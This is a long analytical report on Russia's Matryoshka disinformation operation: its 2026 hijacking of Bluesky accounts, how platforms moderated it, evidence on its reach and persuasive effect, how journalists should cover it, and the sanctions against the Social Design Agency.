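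The doubling in removals does not necessarily mean that the amount of propaganda doubled, because better detection and record-keeping would also have raised the 2026 figure. Bluesky was still building its monitoring in 2025, and it acknowledged that its general anti-spam systems had probably removed other propaganda accounts that it never attributed to an influence operation. The accounts it did link to influence operations made up fewer than two in every thousand of the 2.08 million it removed for all reasons in 2025.

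Bluesky's totals cover every state-backed operation it identified, so they are a poor measure of the hijackings, which began only in April 2026. The couple of hundred hijacked accounts that Darren Linvill tracked would make up about 4 per cent of the 2026 total if Bluesky had counted all of them. It may have counted none, because it was holding those accounts for their owners.

More of the removed posts may have come from another Russian network. IFTAS's *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services* (2025), an advisory that IFTAS kept updating, describes accounts on Mastodon, a separate social network, that automatically copy their posts to Bluesky. IFTAS knew of just over 1,400 such accounts in mid-January 2026 and 2,500 by mid-April. Bluesky has not said how many of the copies it removed or whether its totals include them.

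The claim about speed also fits newly created accounts better than stolen ones, because a fake account's first post is often propaganda, while a hijacked account's first post may be one its owner made long before the hijacking. Bluesky's average of 50 views per post before removal is consistent with fast removal, but a post on a dormant account might get few views however long it stayed up. No outside researcher appears to have checked how quickly Bluesky removed the hijackers' posts.

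### Why hijacked accounts are harder to moderate

Hijacked accounts lack most of the signs that give away a propaganda account, such as a recent creation date, because they belong to real people. IFTAS tells Mastodon administrators to look for disposable email addresses, an odd line in the profile and posts that break off in mid-sentence. CheckFirst looked for profiles that had no banner image, had fewer than ten followers and followed almost nobody. A journalist's account created in 2024 would show almost none of these signs.

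To find hijacked accounts, Bluesky would have to look for changes in behaviour. An account might log in from an unfamiliar country after a year of inactivity, or post a video when it had only shared links before. Either could be innocent, since people travel and return to social media after a break.

Even rare mistakes affect many posts on a platform of this size. Users upload about half a million posts with pictures or video each day, and Bluesky calculates that a 1 per cent error rate in its adult-content filter would affect up to 5,000 items daily. A rule that locked out returning users could easily block more genuine accounts than the operators hijacked.

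The videos themselves may be a better clue, because Matryoshka reuses its clips. Once Bluesky has identified a clip, it could compare new uploads with it and catch copies on any account. The company already does this with known images of child abuse, and a contractor called Hive scans every uploaded picture and video for nudity and graphic content. The transparency report does not say whether Bluesky also matches propaganda videos this way.

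ISD recommended in 2025 that platforms coordinate to identify clips that appear on several sites. If X or TikTok had shared copies of known fakes, Bluesky could have recognised them on the first upload. Matching software can often recognise a copy even if the operators crop it differently or lower its resolution. A new video would still get through until somebody identified it as fake.

Bluesky's usual penalties are poorly suited to hijacked accounts. It removes coordinated fake accounts immediately and permanently because it assumes their owners are acting in bad faith. It temporarily suspends people who behave badly in discussions. It issued 13,192 of these suspensions in 2025, and 69 per cent lasted only 24 hours. Permanently banning a hijacked account would take away an innocent person's posts and followers, while suspending it for a day would do nothing about the stolen password.

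Suspending the account until the owner resets it avoids both problems, but it locks out the victim. Followers who find a reporter's account suspended may assume that the reporter broke the rules. For someone who uses Bluesky to find sources or promote articles, even a few days without access could matter. Suspending a dormant account does much less harm, and the suspension can keep the account out of the operators' hands until the owner returns.

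During large spam attacks, Bluesky's software attaches a "needs-review" label that holds an account while moderators investigate. It labeled about 370,000 accounts this way in 2025. Bluesky describes the label as a way to limit the effect on users, and this gentler approach might help with doubtful cases. The company has not said whether it used the label against the hijackers.

### What did Bluesky tell the owners?

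The Star reported that many owners learned of the hijacking only when they were locked out. Bluesky does not appear to have replied publicly to Wood's complaint that it told her little. It did not address the owners in its statement to the New York Times, and its safety team did not explain how the intruders had probably got in until weeks after she lost access.

The owner of a hijacked account would need to know when the intruder logged in, what appeared on the account and whether the intruder read any private messages. Journalists have particular reason to worry, because their messages may include conversations with confidential sources. Neither Bluesky nor the researchers has said whether the operators read private messages. Bluesky might reasonably leave such details out of an email, because the intruder may also control the owner's inbox, but it could show them in the app once the owner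 had regained control.

Suspended users can appeal in the app, and a human moderator reviews every appeal. Users who have lost only a post must appeal by email, because deleted posts no longer appear in the app. In 2025, 267,509 users appealed at least once. Most appeals concerned labels that software had attached to posts, so a hijacking victim may have to wait behind people with less urgent complaints. Bluesky wrote that it was building tools to show users the outcome of their appeals more clearly. This would help people like Jake Tucker, who did not seem to know how he got his account back.

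### How does Bluesky compare with X and TikTok?

In 2025, Bluesky removed Matryoshka's material more thoroughly than X did. CheckFirst and Reset Tech found that Bluesky had suspended more than 65 per cent of the accounts they identified on its platform, while X had done little. ISD, which counted posts, also found that Bluesky did better, but that X improved sharply within a few months.

| Study | Period | Measure | Bluesky | X | TikTok |
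|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckFirst and Reset Tech | September 2024 to May 2025 | Identified accounts suspended | Over 65 per cent | Little action | Not compared here |
| ISD | January to March 2025 | Sampled posts removed | Not compared here | 20 per cent | Not compared here |
| ISD | April to June 2025 | Sampled posts removed | Over 90 per cent | 73 per cent | Over 90 per cent |

The gap between 65 and 90 per cent does not measure how much Bluesky improved, because CheckFirst counted accounts and ISD counted posts, and suspending one busy account can remove many posts. The periods also differ. TikTok's high rate covers only about five weeks, because the operation did not start posting there until late May 2025.

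ISD suggested that removal rates were high because the platforms may have put more effort into investigating the operation, or because its methods may have become so predictable that automated systems caught them. On X, for instance, one group of bots made all its reposts of a message within the same minute. Bluesky's moderators removed a larger share of the posts without that clue, since the operation had no visible bots there, though they also had a much smaller platform to watch.

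Neither study measured how long the posts stayed up, so a platform that deleted every post after a month would get a perfect score, even if most of the audience had already seen them. ISD found that one TikTok account posing as a Euronews journalist had reached nearly 300,000 views, although bots may have produced many of them.

No published study appears to compare how the three platforms treated Matryoshka in 2026. The figures X has released are too broad to fill this gap. X told MPs that it had suspended 800 million accounts over twelve months and that it considered Russia the most active state behind manipulation attempts (Milmo, 2026, *X suspends 800m accounts in one year amid ‘massive’ scale of manipulation*). That is more accounts than X has users, so most were presumably spam accounts created in bulk. The total indicates the scale of abuse on X but doesn't measure how much of Matryoshka's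 material X misses.

NATO StratCom COE tested X more directly by buying fake engagement for harmless posts, in an evaluation written around mid-2024. X removed roughly half of the fake accounts and interactions that the researchers identified, and they called this a notable improvement. The result suggests that X was already getting better at removal before ISD recorded its higher removal rate. However, the test did not involve Matryoshka and is too old to show how X performed in 2026.

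The 2026 evidence is less favorable to Bluesky than the 2025 figures. *Roska Bridge* (Zoé D., 2026), a CheckFirst investigation, examined the network that copies posts from Mastodon and described its accounts as "barely monitored" on Bluesky. Two of them had been active for two weeks, and the network's accounts posted as many as 200 times in 24 hours. These findings are hard to reconcile with removal within hours, at least for this network.

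However, CheckFirst's description may be too harsh. In its own data, accounts disappeared from Bluesky after a few weeks while their originals on Mastodon remained active, which suggests that Bluesky was removing them. Bridgy, the free service that copies the posts, told CheckFirst that Bluesky looked for these accounts and took them down. CheckFirst was also more likely to notice accounts that survived for a while than those that Bluesky removed on the first day. Bluesky did not answer the questions that CheckFirst sent in June 2026.

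### Accounts that Bluesky does not host

Bluesky has less control over accounts on other people's servers. It was able to suspend the hijacked accounts and have their owners reset them, presumably because the accounts were on its own servers. An independent server keeps its own users' login details, so only its operator can lock out an intruder. Even if Bluesky hides such an account in its own app, other apps may still show its posts.

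The operators of the Mastodon network exploit a similar division of responsibility. Mastodon consists of thousands of servers, each with its own administrator and rules. The operators open an account on one of them, post there for about ten days and then use Bridgy to copy their posts to Bluesky. If Bluesky removes the copies, the Mastodon account stays online and can keep posting to users there. Zoé D. gives the example of Uqige_Yxu, which had disappeared from Bluesky but was still reposting Russian propaganda on Mastodon.

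CheckFirst contacted ten Mastodon administrators about the accounts on their servers, and two replied. One said that moderators dealt with reports within hours. The other had noticed that the operators got around manual approval of new members by waiting until an administrator approved one convincing profile, then using it to invite more propaganda accounts.

Many of these services have few people to deal with such tactics. Bridgy's two staff members both work part-time and told CheckFirst that they had no deep expertise in misinformation. In January 2026, IFTAS stopped reporting the accounts one by one because recording and reporting them took too long. For a 2024 study of networks made up of independent servers, Roth and Lai reviewed written policies and interviewed developers, administrators and moderators. They also found the services poorly equipped against spam and coordinated campaigns,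 because they lacked good moderation tools and a reliable way to pay for moderation.

By late 2026, the operators had begun to bypass the bridge by using new accounts on independent AT Protocol servers. In its advisory of 5 December, IFTAS attributes both these accounts and the Mastodon accounts to Portal Kombat. The advisory does not mention hijacked accounts. The move makes moderation harder for Bluesky because the new accounts lack the "ap.brid.gy" ending that makes copies arriving through Bridgy easy to find.

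The people running the operation also avoid attention by opening only a handful of accounts a day on each server, so an hourly limit on sign-ups would not stop them. IFTAS advises server operators to reject or review sign-ups from disposable email addresses and to add a test that is hard for software to pass. Operators who are not watching their server should require an invitation code or stop accepting new accounts. IFTAS has published a list of suspected accounts, which it was still updating by hand in December, and was trying to contact the operators of the servers hosting them.

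This advice only works if a server has an active administrator. For Mastodon, IFTAS already keeps a list of abandoned and unmanaged servers that other administrators can block, and it may add AT Protocol servers that fail to deal with the problem. Blocking a whole server takes much less work than dealing with each account separately, but it also cuts off any genuine users there.

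## Did the campaign reach or persuade anyone?

The only published measure of the campaign's audience comes from Bluesky's safety team, which said in late May 2026 that "posts averaged 50 views" before the company took them down. That is a small audience for an operation that broke into hundreds of accounts. But it is unclear which posts the average covers, and view counts don't show whether anyone believed the posts.

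### What does the 50-view figure cover?

AFP, whose report Arab News published, applied the figure to the hijackings. But in the few words AFP quoted, "posts" might mean everything published by the 4,907 accounts Bluesky removed in 2026 for state-backed activity of any kind, a total it released at about the same time. AFP's reading is more natural, since the safety team was explaining the hijackings.

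The difference matters because most of the 4,907 accounts were probably new and had hardly any followers, which would pull the average down. If hijacked accounts published 5 per cent of the posts and averaged 500 views per post, the other posts would need to average only about 26 views for the overall average to be 50. Outsiders cannot test either reading, because Bluesky publicly shows a post's likes, replies and reposts, but not its views.

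Bluesky removed as many as "a couple of thousand" posts, according to The Star. If AFP is right about 50 views per post, 2,000 posts would have received roughly 100,000 views. The number of people would be lower, perhaps much lower, because somebody who scrolled past ten of the fakes would account for ten views. Some views may also have come from moderators and researchers looking for the posts.

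Counting other omitted views would raise the total. Bluesky counted views before removal, so the average probably leaves out posts that Bluesky never found or the account owners deleted themselves. Ben Gilbert's police video, which may have stayed up for weeks, could be one of them. The total also excludes people who saw a screenshot, or who watched the same video on X or Telegram.

An average can also hide one big success. If a single post had 50,000 views, the other 1,999 would need only 25 each to produce the same average. Audiences on social media are often this uneven. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta, who helped run the Stanford Internet Observatory's research on influence operations, gives an example from the 2022 US midterm elections. Six networks that Twitter had connected to China and Iran produced 705,864 tweets, and 84 per cent of them received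 no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 likes, shares and other interactions.

Bluesky could clear up most of this by publishing the median and highest view counts for posts from hijacked accounts, without naming the owners.

### Why is a view not persuasion?

Platforms generally count a view when a post appears on somebody's screen, even if the person scrolls past after a second with the sound off. For the video on Gilbert's account to change an opinion, a viewer would have to watch it, take it for a real news report, believe that aid to Ukraine had caused the shortage of French police, and still believe it later. Some viewers would drop out at each step. Others would already have opposed the aid, so the video could only confirm their view.

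To measure persuasion, researchers need to know what people believed before and after they saw the material, and to compare them with similar people who did not see it. No such study appears to exist for Matryoshka. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference*, a British report whose examples include the SDA's Doppelgänger operation, discusses why such effects are hard to estimate. One complication is that Russia runs several operations at once, with different methods and targets.

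The best peer-reviewed evidence concerns an older Russian operation, in which the Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2023) combined repeated surveys of US Twitter users with data on which of the agency's posts could have appeared in their feeds during the 2016 election. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, which was concentrated among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

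Bail, Guay, Maloney and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes and behaviors of American Twitter users in late 2017*. They followed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats for a month and found no evidence that interacting with the agency's accounts had substantially changed any of six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. The people who interacted most were heavy Twitter users with a strong interest in politics, who probably already had firm opinions.

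Both studies cover only Twitter and could have missed small effects. They also examined accounts of invented people, whereas the Bluesky posts appeared under real people's names. A colleague's endorsement may well be more persuasive than a stranger's, so the studies are an imperfect guide to the Bluesky campaign. Still, the agency's accounts had far more time to build an audience than the hijackers did, and researchers could not find a clear effect from those accounts.

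### How far do Matryoshka's posts usually travel?

Bluesky's low figure fits what researchers have found on other platforms. ISD's July 2025 study of roughly 300 accounts found no substantial engagement from real users on the posts that were still online. Bots seem to have produced most or all of the visible activity on X and TikTok. On X, one group of bots reposted a message once a minute for hours. Some TikTok accounts had more likes than views, in one case nearly ten times as many, which is hard to explain if people were watching the videos before liking them.

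In that study, the analysts could not review how users had reacted to most of the sampled posts, because the platforms had already removed them. Moderators might also have noticed widely shared posts sooner, so the surviving posts could look weaker than the whole sample. However, the posts sampled on Bluesky averaged less than one like each, and a large success among the removed posts would have raised that average noticeably.

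The operation did no better after another year of practice. Maristany de las Casas describes the 269 posts about German elections that ISD collected on X, posted on 21 days between 24 June and 1 September 2026. More than a third referred vaguely to the "September Elections", while most of the others attacked specific candidates in individual states. The operators misspelled names and assigned politicians to the wrong parties. One account made four different accusations against the same left-wing candidate within three weeks, apparently to see which would catch on.

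Some of these posts had high view counts but little other engagement. The post with 110,200 views had no comments and 405 likes, or about one like for every 270 views. Another post went from nine views just after publication to 114,600 a few minutes later. The analysts also used Brandwatch, a social media monitoring tool, and found that all the likes on one post had arrived in a single burst within an hour of publication. Likes from real readers would be more spread out, because people come across a post at different times.

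The published study did not examine all 269 posts in this much detail, so it does not show what share of their views was fake.

The same thing happened in Sweden that August. In *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*, Saman Nazari of Alliance4Europe and Julia Smirnova of CeMAS examined videos that Matryoshka had published less than a month before the country's election. Each post had between 133,000 and 211,000 views and between 263 and 397 reposts. They concluded that bots had probably produced a substantial share of the apparent audience, and that few real people had responded.

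The count of 50 views on Bluesky may be a more accurate measure of audience than these numbers from X. Bots on X can give an operator a six-figure view count without anybody seeing the posts, whereas ISD found no bots promoting the operation's posts on Bluesky. The difference between the two view counts would therefore mostly reflect bot activity. Nazari and Smirnova also wrote that Bluesky now generally removed Matryoshka's material before it became widely visible.

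### The video that millions saw

The best evidence against dismissing Matryoshka is a fake news report from February 2025. It carried the branding of the American entertainment channel E! News and claimed that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had paid five actors between $1.5 million and $20 million each to visit Ukraine. The payments were supposedly meant to make President Volodymyr Zelensky more popular with Americans.

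The claim circulated on Russian Telegram channels and pro-Kremlin websites before it reached a large American audience. On 5 February, an anonymous right-leaning account with more than 700,000 followers posted the video on X. Elon Musk, who had about 220 million followers, and Donald Trump Jr. then shared it. The Russian outlets Agentstvo and Holod and the tracking project Bot Blocker traced the video to Matryoshka, according to Meduza's *Elon Musk and Trump Jr. repost fake E! News video about USAID* (2025).

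E! News disowned the video, and the actor Ben Stiller said he had paid for his own trip. In *False claims USAID paid celebs to visit Ukraine*, written for the Australian news agency AAP, Atkinson (2025) searched a federal spending database and found no evidence that USAID had funded any of the visits. X users added a note saying that the video was fake, but it stayed online. ISD put its total views at more than 4.2 million, about 42 times the rough total for all the posts that Bluesky removed.

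The claim that USAID wasted money on celebrities was the only one of the 135 items in ISD's sample from early 2025 that attracted substantial interest from real users. It was less extreme than most of the others and sounded plausible to people who already thought badly of USAID.

Luck and preparation both played a part. Darren Linvill of Clemson told the Washington Post that the operators had first placed the video with a network of pro-Russian influencers who had real followers (Oremus and Jiménez, 2025, *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID*). They had also chosen a good moment, since President Trump had frozen foreign aid on 20 January and Musk was already attacking USAID repeatedly in his posts.

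The video probably didn't change much. The government had begun dismantling USAID before Musk shared it, so the video cannot have caused that decision. It may have hardened some people's dislike of the agency or of Zelensky, but nobody appears to have measured this. The case does show that Matryoshka can reach millions of people when someone with a huge audience wants its story to be true and shares it.

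No prominent person is known to have shared one of the hijackers' posts on Bluesky. The operators would also have found fewer users willing to spread their posts there than on X, because many Bluesky users had left X over their dislike of Musk's politics. A journalist's hijacked account might have helped a video spread if colleagues had reposted it without checking it, but no published case describes this.

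### Do a few successes justify the cost?

Linvill told the New York Times that a couple of lucky hits would be enough "for this to be worth it". Joseph Bodnar of ISD made nearly the same argument about the USAID video, saying one popular video in a hundred would achieve the operation's goal. AI strengthens this argument by making each attempt cheaper. Oremus and Jiménez cite an April 2025 paper by Linvill and other researchers, who found that AI let propagandists produce more material, faster, without making it less credible to the people who saw it.

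The lack of a comparable success since then does not refute Linvill, because an operation that depends on rare hits can be expected to have long runs of failures. If every post had the 1-in-135 chance of success that ISD's early sample implies, a batch of 269 posts would still produce no hits about one time in seven. The real odds probably differ from this estimate, because many posts repeat the same story and a single success is a poor basis for calculating a rate.

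Whether the results are worth the cost is harder to assess. Nobody outside Russia knows what Matryoshka costs, and four million views have no obvious value to the Kremlin unless some of the viewers changed their minds or behaviour. Linvill's argument explains well why the operators keep trying. It is weaker as evidence of harm, because whoever funds the campaign can be satisfied with a high view count whether or not it reflects any influence.

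### Is Matryoshka a perception hack?

Bodnar told AFP that a sophisticated operation does not necessarily have an impact. He said Matryoshka's effect comes more from how the public perceives it than from its ability to persuade anyone online. He called it "a perception hack", meaning an operation that works by making people believe it is powerful.

On Bluesky, this process could start with the operators taking over a reporter's account and posting a video that 50 people see. Journalists would then write about it, because a hijacked reporter is a better story than another anonymous bot. Their readers would learn that Russia can post from the accounts of people they trust, and some would become more suspicious of what they read on Bluesky. The operators would not need to convince anyone of the false claim about French police for this to happen.

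On a Lawfare podcast, Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins University professor who studies Russian disinformation, described a feedback loop in influence operations more broadly, in which shared fear of them helps make them a significant threat and attracts more states and contractors to the business. *Flunking the New York Times Test*, an article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, likewise argues that exposure is not always bad for Russia and that the all-powerful Kremlin is a myth worth abandoning.

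Files from the SDA support part of this explanation. The company's folder on the "Doppelgänger group" held both reposts of the false story about Zelensky's yachts and attempts to debunk it. JD Vance, then a senator, had alluded to the story on a podcast in December 2023. Lyndell reports that the folder was meant for the Presidential Administration. Since the company filed a debunking alongside a politician's repost, it was evidently prepared to count both as results.

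CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025), a study of leaked SDA files about advertising on Meta's platforms, similarly found that SDA closely followed press coverage of Doppelgänger, and reports by Meta and outside researchers, to judge how effective its campaign was. This makes sense for a contractor, which can more easily show a client a newspaper article about a dangerous Russian campaign as evidence of its work than show that German voters have changed their minds.

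This does not show that the SDA set out to be debunked. Public relations firms collect their clients' press cuttings, including hostile ones, and the SDA may also have wanted to know which of its methods researchers had discovered. The files that Lyndell and CheckFirst describe concern what they call Doppelgänger, so they are only indirect evidence about Matryoshka. Lyndell judges that the team behind the folder has had more failures than successes.

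The evidence therefore better supports a perception hack aimed at the client than one aimed at the public. Bodnar told the Washington Post that someone who has fallen for a fake with a news outlet's logo is more likely to doubt the outlet's next video. That is plausible, but no survey has tested whether people who read about the Bluesky hijackings trusted journalists or the platform less afterwards.

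Fear of Russian accounts can also cast suspicion on real people. Reason (2023), an American libertarian magazine, reports that a widely cited list of supposed Russian bots on Twitter included legitimate right-leaning accounts. Twitter's head of trust and safety thought the list was worthless but did not say so publicly. The Bluesky campaign could encourage the same mistake. A user who sees propaganda on an economist's page may reasonably wonder whether the economist is a troll, or whether an intruder posted an unpopular opinion on someone else's page.

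### Should journalists report on it?

If the operators want coverage, every article about Matryoshka helps them a little, even one that exposes it. ISD concluded in July 2025 that researchers and journalists should report on the operation only if it attracted notable interest from real users, changed its tactics, or left enough data to reveal patterns that help people detect it. Otherwise, repeated reports about a weak campaign would make it seem stronger and introduce its stories to new readers.

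The Bluesky hijackings met the second of these conditions, so the New York Times had a good reason to cover them even if almost nobody had seen the posts. The way news organisations presented them is easier to criticise. The New York Times article, as The Star reprinted it, gives the number of accounts and posts but no estimate of how many people saw them, though Bluesky's average only came out several days later. The Star's headline also referred to the Kremlin "hacking its platform", although the intruders had apparently logged in to individual accounts with leaked passwords. AFP included the 50 views and Bodnar's warning about impact, but placed them at the end.

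More people have almost certainly read about the campaign than saw the original posts, but the coverage did not necessarily help the operators. The articles said the content was fake and gave the false claims only a sentence or two, so readers were more likely to remember the account hijackings than the supposed shortage of French police. Embedding the videos would have helped Matryoshka much more. Nazari and Smirnova advise journalists and fact-checkers not to reproduce the claims or images without a good reason, and to explain the context when they do.

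Fact-checkers mainly have to decide which videos are worth their time. Matryoshka sent the Swedish videos directly to TjekDet, a Danish fact-checking organisation, apparently hoping for a response. Nazari and Smirnova warned Swedish civil society groups not to check the operation's output item by item. This is sensible advice when bots are the main audience, but somebody still has to notice when a video spreads to real people. The USAID video needed a prompt public correction because millions of people had seen it.

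Staying silent also does harm, and the hijackings show this better than Matryoshka's earlier campaigns. Gilbert learned about the video on his account only because a reporter contacted him. Other owners who had stopped using Bluesky would not have seen a warning in the app, and might have ignored an email from a service they had forgotten. A newspaper article could reach some of them. It could also prompt people to change reused passwords before the intruders tried their accounts, which would do more to stop the campaign than repeated debunking.

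The people and organisations that Matryoshka imitates also have an interest in knowing about the fakes. In its study of early 2025, ISD noted that academics whose voices the operators had cloned could face threats or trouble at work, and it recommended notifying the victims and letting them decide how to respond. Researchers can do much of this privately, for example by calling a university, without drawing new viewers to the fake video.

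Maristany de las Casas thinks people who monitor the operation can reasonably either wait until a post shows signs of spreading or publicise the operation's mistakes and fake audiences to show how weak it is. The second approach counters the perception hack, because a story about bots praising a post that misspells a candidate's name is unlikely to frighten anyone or impress a client. But it still gives the operators publicity, and ISD's own report on 269 largely ignored posts shows how hard it is for researchers to follow the advice to stay quiet.

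### What can outsiders still measure?

Anyone who publishes only when a fake starts to spread must be able to tell whether it is spreading, and this has become harder. Oremus and Jiménez describe how X and Meta shut down tools that researchers had used, while lawsuits, congressional hearings and harassment discouraged independent work on disinformation. The Trump administration also closed the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which had tracked foreign propaganda, and began cancelling research grants.

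Twitter often used to give outside researchers the posts of the influence networks it removed. DiResta's group at Stanford published more than 70 analyses of such networks between 2019 and 2024, and repeatedly had to point out that evidence of a network's effort did not show that it had an impact. She contrasts this with X's 2026 announcement that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, some 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. X disclosed little about their audience. Linvill reconstructed part of the activity and found that essentially nobody had paid attention.

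Bluesky is much more open. *Like-legers op BlueSky* (2026), by Post-X Society, a Dutch group that investigates influence campaigns, describes a network of more than 100 accounts that never posted but gave thousands of likes to help players of the online game Wolvesville earn a badge. The group wrote that finding influence campaigns would be very easy if every platform were as open as Bluesky or Mastodon.

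That openness helps researchers detect coordination more than measure an audience. Anyone can see which accounts liked a Bluesky post, but only the company knows how many people viewed it. X displays a view count on every post, but outsiders must work out how many of the viewers were real.

A dispute in October 2026 showed how readily people fill such gaps with guesses. Between 7 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. Posts on X soon claimed that the strikes had silenced Russian accounts posing as supporters of Trump, the Alternative for Germany (AfD) and the British party Reform UK. Six of the most popular posts together drew 6.3 million views, and Zelensky and the newspaper Le Parisien repeated versions of the claim.

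The claims relied heavily on a real chart that showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4 per cent of its recent peak. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* explains that most of that traffic came from the software that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, and that the chart did not count social media accounts. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, noted that much of the other supposed evidence was people saying that social media felt more pleasant.

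Graphika could test the story because it was already tracking the communities in question and had a record of their normal activity to compare with the chart. Accounts in its AfD communities published 40,365 posts on Sunday 11 October, 4 per cent fewer than the 42,040 they published a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, their Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 per cent from one week to the next.

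## Have sanctions and exposure stopped the operation?

Matryoshka was still publishing new fakes in November 2026, so neither sanctions nor publicity has stopped it. It is much harder to tell whether they have slowed it. The EU sanctioned the SDA at the end of July 2023, and the earliest known traces of Matryoshka date from that August. If Clemson is right that the SDA runs Matryoshka, the company was already under sanctions during nearly all the activity researchers have seen.

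### The measures against the SDA

| Date | Who acted | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2023 | EU | Sanctions on the SDA, its sister company Structura and Ilya Gambashidze |
| 20 March 2024 | US | Sanctions on the same three and Nikolai Tupikin |
| 4 September 2024 | US | Seizure of 32 Doppelgänger web domains |
| 28 October 2024 | UK | Sanctions on the SDA, Structura, Gambashidze, Tupikin and project director Andrey Perla |
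| November 2025 | UK | Sanctions on AEZA Group, which provided hosting for SDA campaigns |
| 11 May 2026 | UK | Sanctions on 49 SDA employees and on Caspian 2030, a new SDA vehicle |

The EU responded to Doppelgänger with *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1563* (2023), which holds the SDA responsible for fake government and news websites, mainly in Germany, France, Italy, Ukraine and the UK. The regulation lists the SDA and Structura at the same Moscow address.

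The United States imposed sanctions eight months later. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Actors Supporting Kremlin-Directed Malign Influence Efforts* (2024) describes more than 60 sites that imitated real news sites and copied even their cookie notices.

Those sanctions helped prosecutors seize the domains. The SDA, Structura and Sergei Kiriyenko of the Presidential Administration were under US sanctions by September 2024, so using US-based domains for their benefit broke sanctions law. That violation made the payments for the domains money laundering. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation* also relies on trademark law, because addresses such as washingtonpost.pm used newspapers' registered names.

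By October 2024, the UK government had counted at least 120 imitation sites. In *UK sanctions Putin's interference actors*, it scorned the results, saying the SDA's bots and fake sites drew so little interaction that the company had considered buying views.

The package of 11 May 2026 extended sanctions further down the hierarchy, to the writers, translators and video makers who produce the material. It covered 85 people and organisations, 56 of them for information warfare and the rest for the deportation and indoctrination of Ukrainian children. The UK government's *UK targets hostile and heinous Russian activity with latest sanctions* describes campaigns planned by the SDA as "almost certainly tasked by the Russian Presidential Administration". It gives the example of Armenia, where the company planned to set up pro-Russian organisations and help pro-Russian figures gain power.

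*UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2026), a UK government policy paper updated the same day, gives a running total of three senior SDA figures and 63 other employees. Britain had therefore named 14 of those employees before May.

None of these announcements mentions Matryoshka or Bluesky. They can affect Matryoshka only if the SDA runs or supplies it, and researchers still dispute who does. *Fact check* (Weber, 2026), a Deutsche Welle article, reports that the gnidaproject researchers have connected Matryoshka to Storm-1516 instead. If they are right, Britain's December 2025 sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the Moscow think tank that supported Storm-1516, would be more relevant.

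Britain's next step was the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's July update to *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2026), which added ten affiliates of Rybar, a Russian media company that promotes the war. The update did not concern the SDA either.

### What can sanctions do to a translator in Moscow?

A British listing freezes whatever the person owns in the UK, forbids people and companies there to pay or supply them, and usually bars them from entering the country. American sanctions work much the same way, but they also cover payments that only pass through the United States. They extend automatically to any company in which listed people together own at least half. The U.S. Department of the Treasury also warns banks that they could be sanctioned themselves for certain dealings with listed people, which gives banks in other countries a reason to refuse such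 customers.

A sanctioned translator who lives in Moscow, earns roubles and has no foreign bank account would lose almost nothing at first. If the translator later wanted to take a master's degree in London or freelance for a British client, the sanctions would prevent it. Employers in other countries may also turn down an applicant whose name is on a sanctions list.

This probably matters more to SDA staff than to most Russians, because the company needs people who write well in French, German or English. The MGIMO graduates whom Lyndell found in the wider team, for example, may well want international careers. Matryoshka also seems to depend on regular staff. Weber found that its German campaign in the summer of 2026 ran only on weekdays, which suggests that the people running it work office hours.

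Sanctions don't let British police arrest anyone in Russia, and they don't stop the Russian state from paying a Russian contractor through a Russian bank. They also affect only people a government has identified.

Seizing domains is better suited to stopping Doppelgänger than Matryoshka. Each of Doppelgänger's copied websites needs an address, which a court can order a domain company to hand over. Matryoshka posts its videos directly on social networks, and in the Bluesky campaign it used its victims' accounts, so there was no SDA property to seize.

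### The dates around the hijackings

The hijackers began posting in April, and Bluesky suspended the reporter Pamela Wood's account on 28 April. Britain announced its sanctions on Monday 11 May. The New York Times reported on 21 May, in an article reprinted by The Star, that the posts had continued until at least the previous week, the same week as the British announcement.

The operators evidently did not stop at once. However, the last posts the newspaper knew of may have appeared only hours or days after the announcement, and sanctions could not be expected to close an office within a week. The sanctions were probably not a response to the hijackings. Britain did not mention the hijackings, and the public did not learn of them for another ten days.

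The older sanctions are a fairer test. When the hijackings began, the SDA had been under EU sanctions for more than two and a half years, American sanctions for two years and British sanctions for about 18 months. If the company was behind the campaign, these sanctions did not deter it from breaking into American journalists' accounts.

Operation Undercut, which Recorded Future attributes to the SDA, was active by December 2023. So the company was apparently running a new campaign within five months of the EU listing.

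### What did Matryoshka do after May?

Matryoshka had turned to Germany's September elections by 24 June, about a month after the New York Times and AFP reported on the hijackings. By early August, Deutsche Welle's fact-checkers had identified more than 180 fakes on X, Bluesky and TikTok, using an archive kept by Antibot4Navalny.

The operation targeted Eric Stehr, a student standing for the Left party in the state of Saxony-Anhalt. Fake reports with the logos of well-known German news organisations linked him to a murder, university sex parties and a grading scandal. Police told Deutsche Welle that he was not under investigation, and the university knew of no such parties or scandal. Stehr asked X to remove one of the videos, but the company said it "saw no reason to take it down". He planned to file a criminal complaint, though a German court would struggle to reach whoever made the videos.

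Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, publicly linked the campaign to Matryoshka, according to The Insider. Its analysts described short videos in English meant to set eastern and western Germans against each other, and bots on X that called for dividing the country. The campaign was still running on 2 September, when Maristany de las Casas finished collecting material for ISD.

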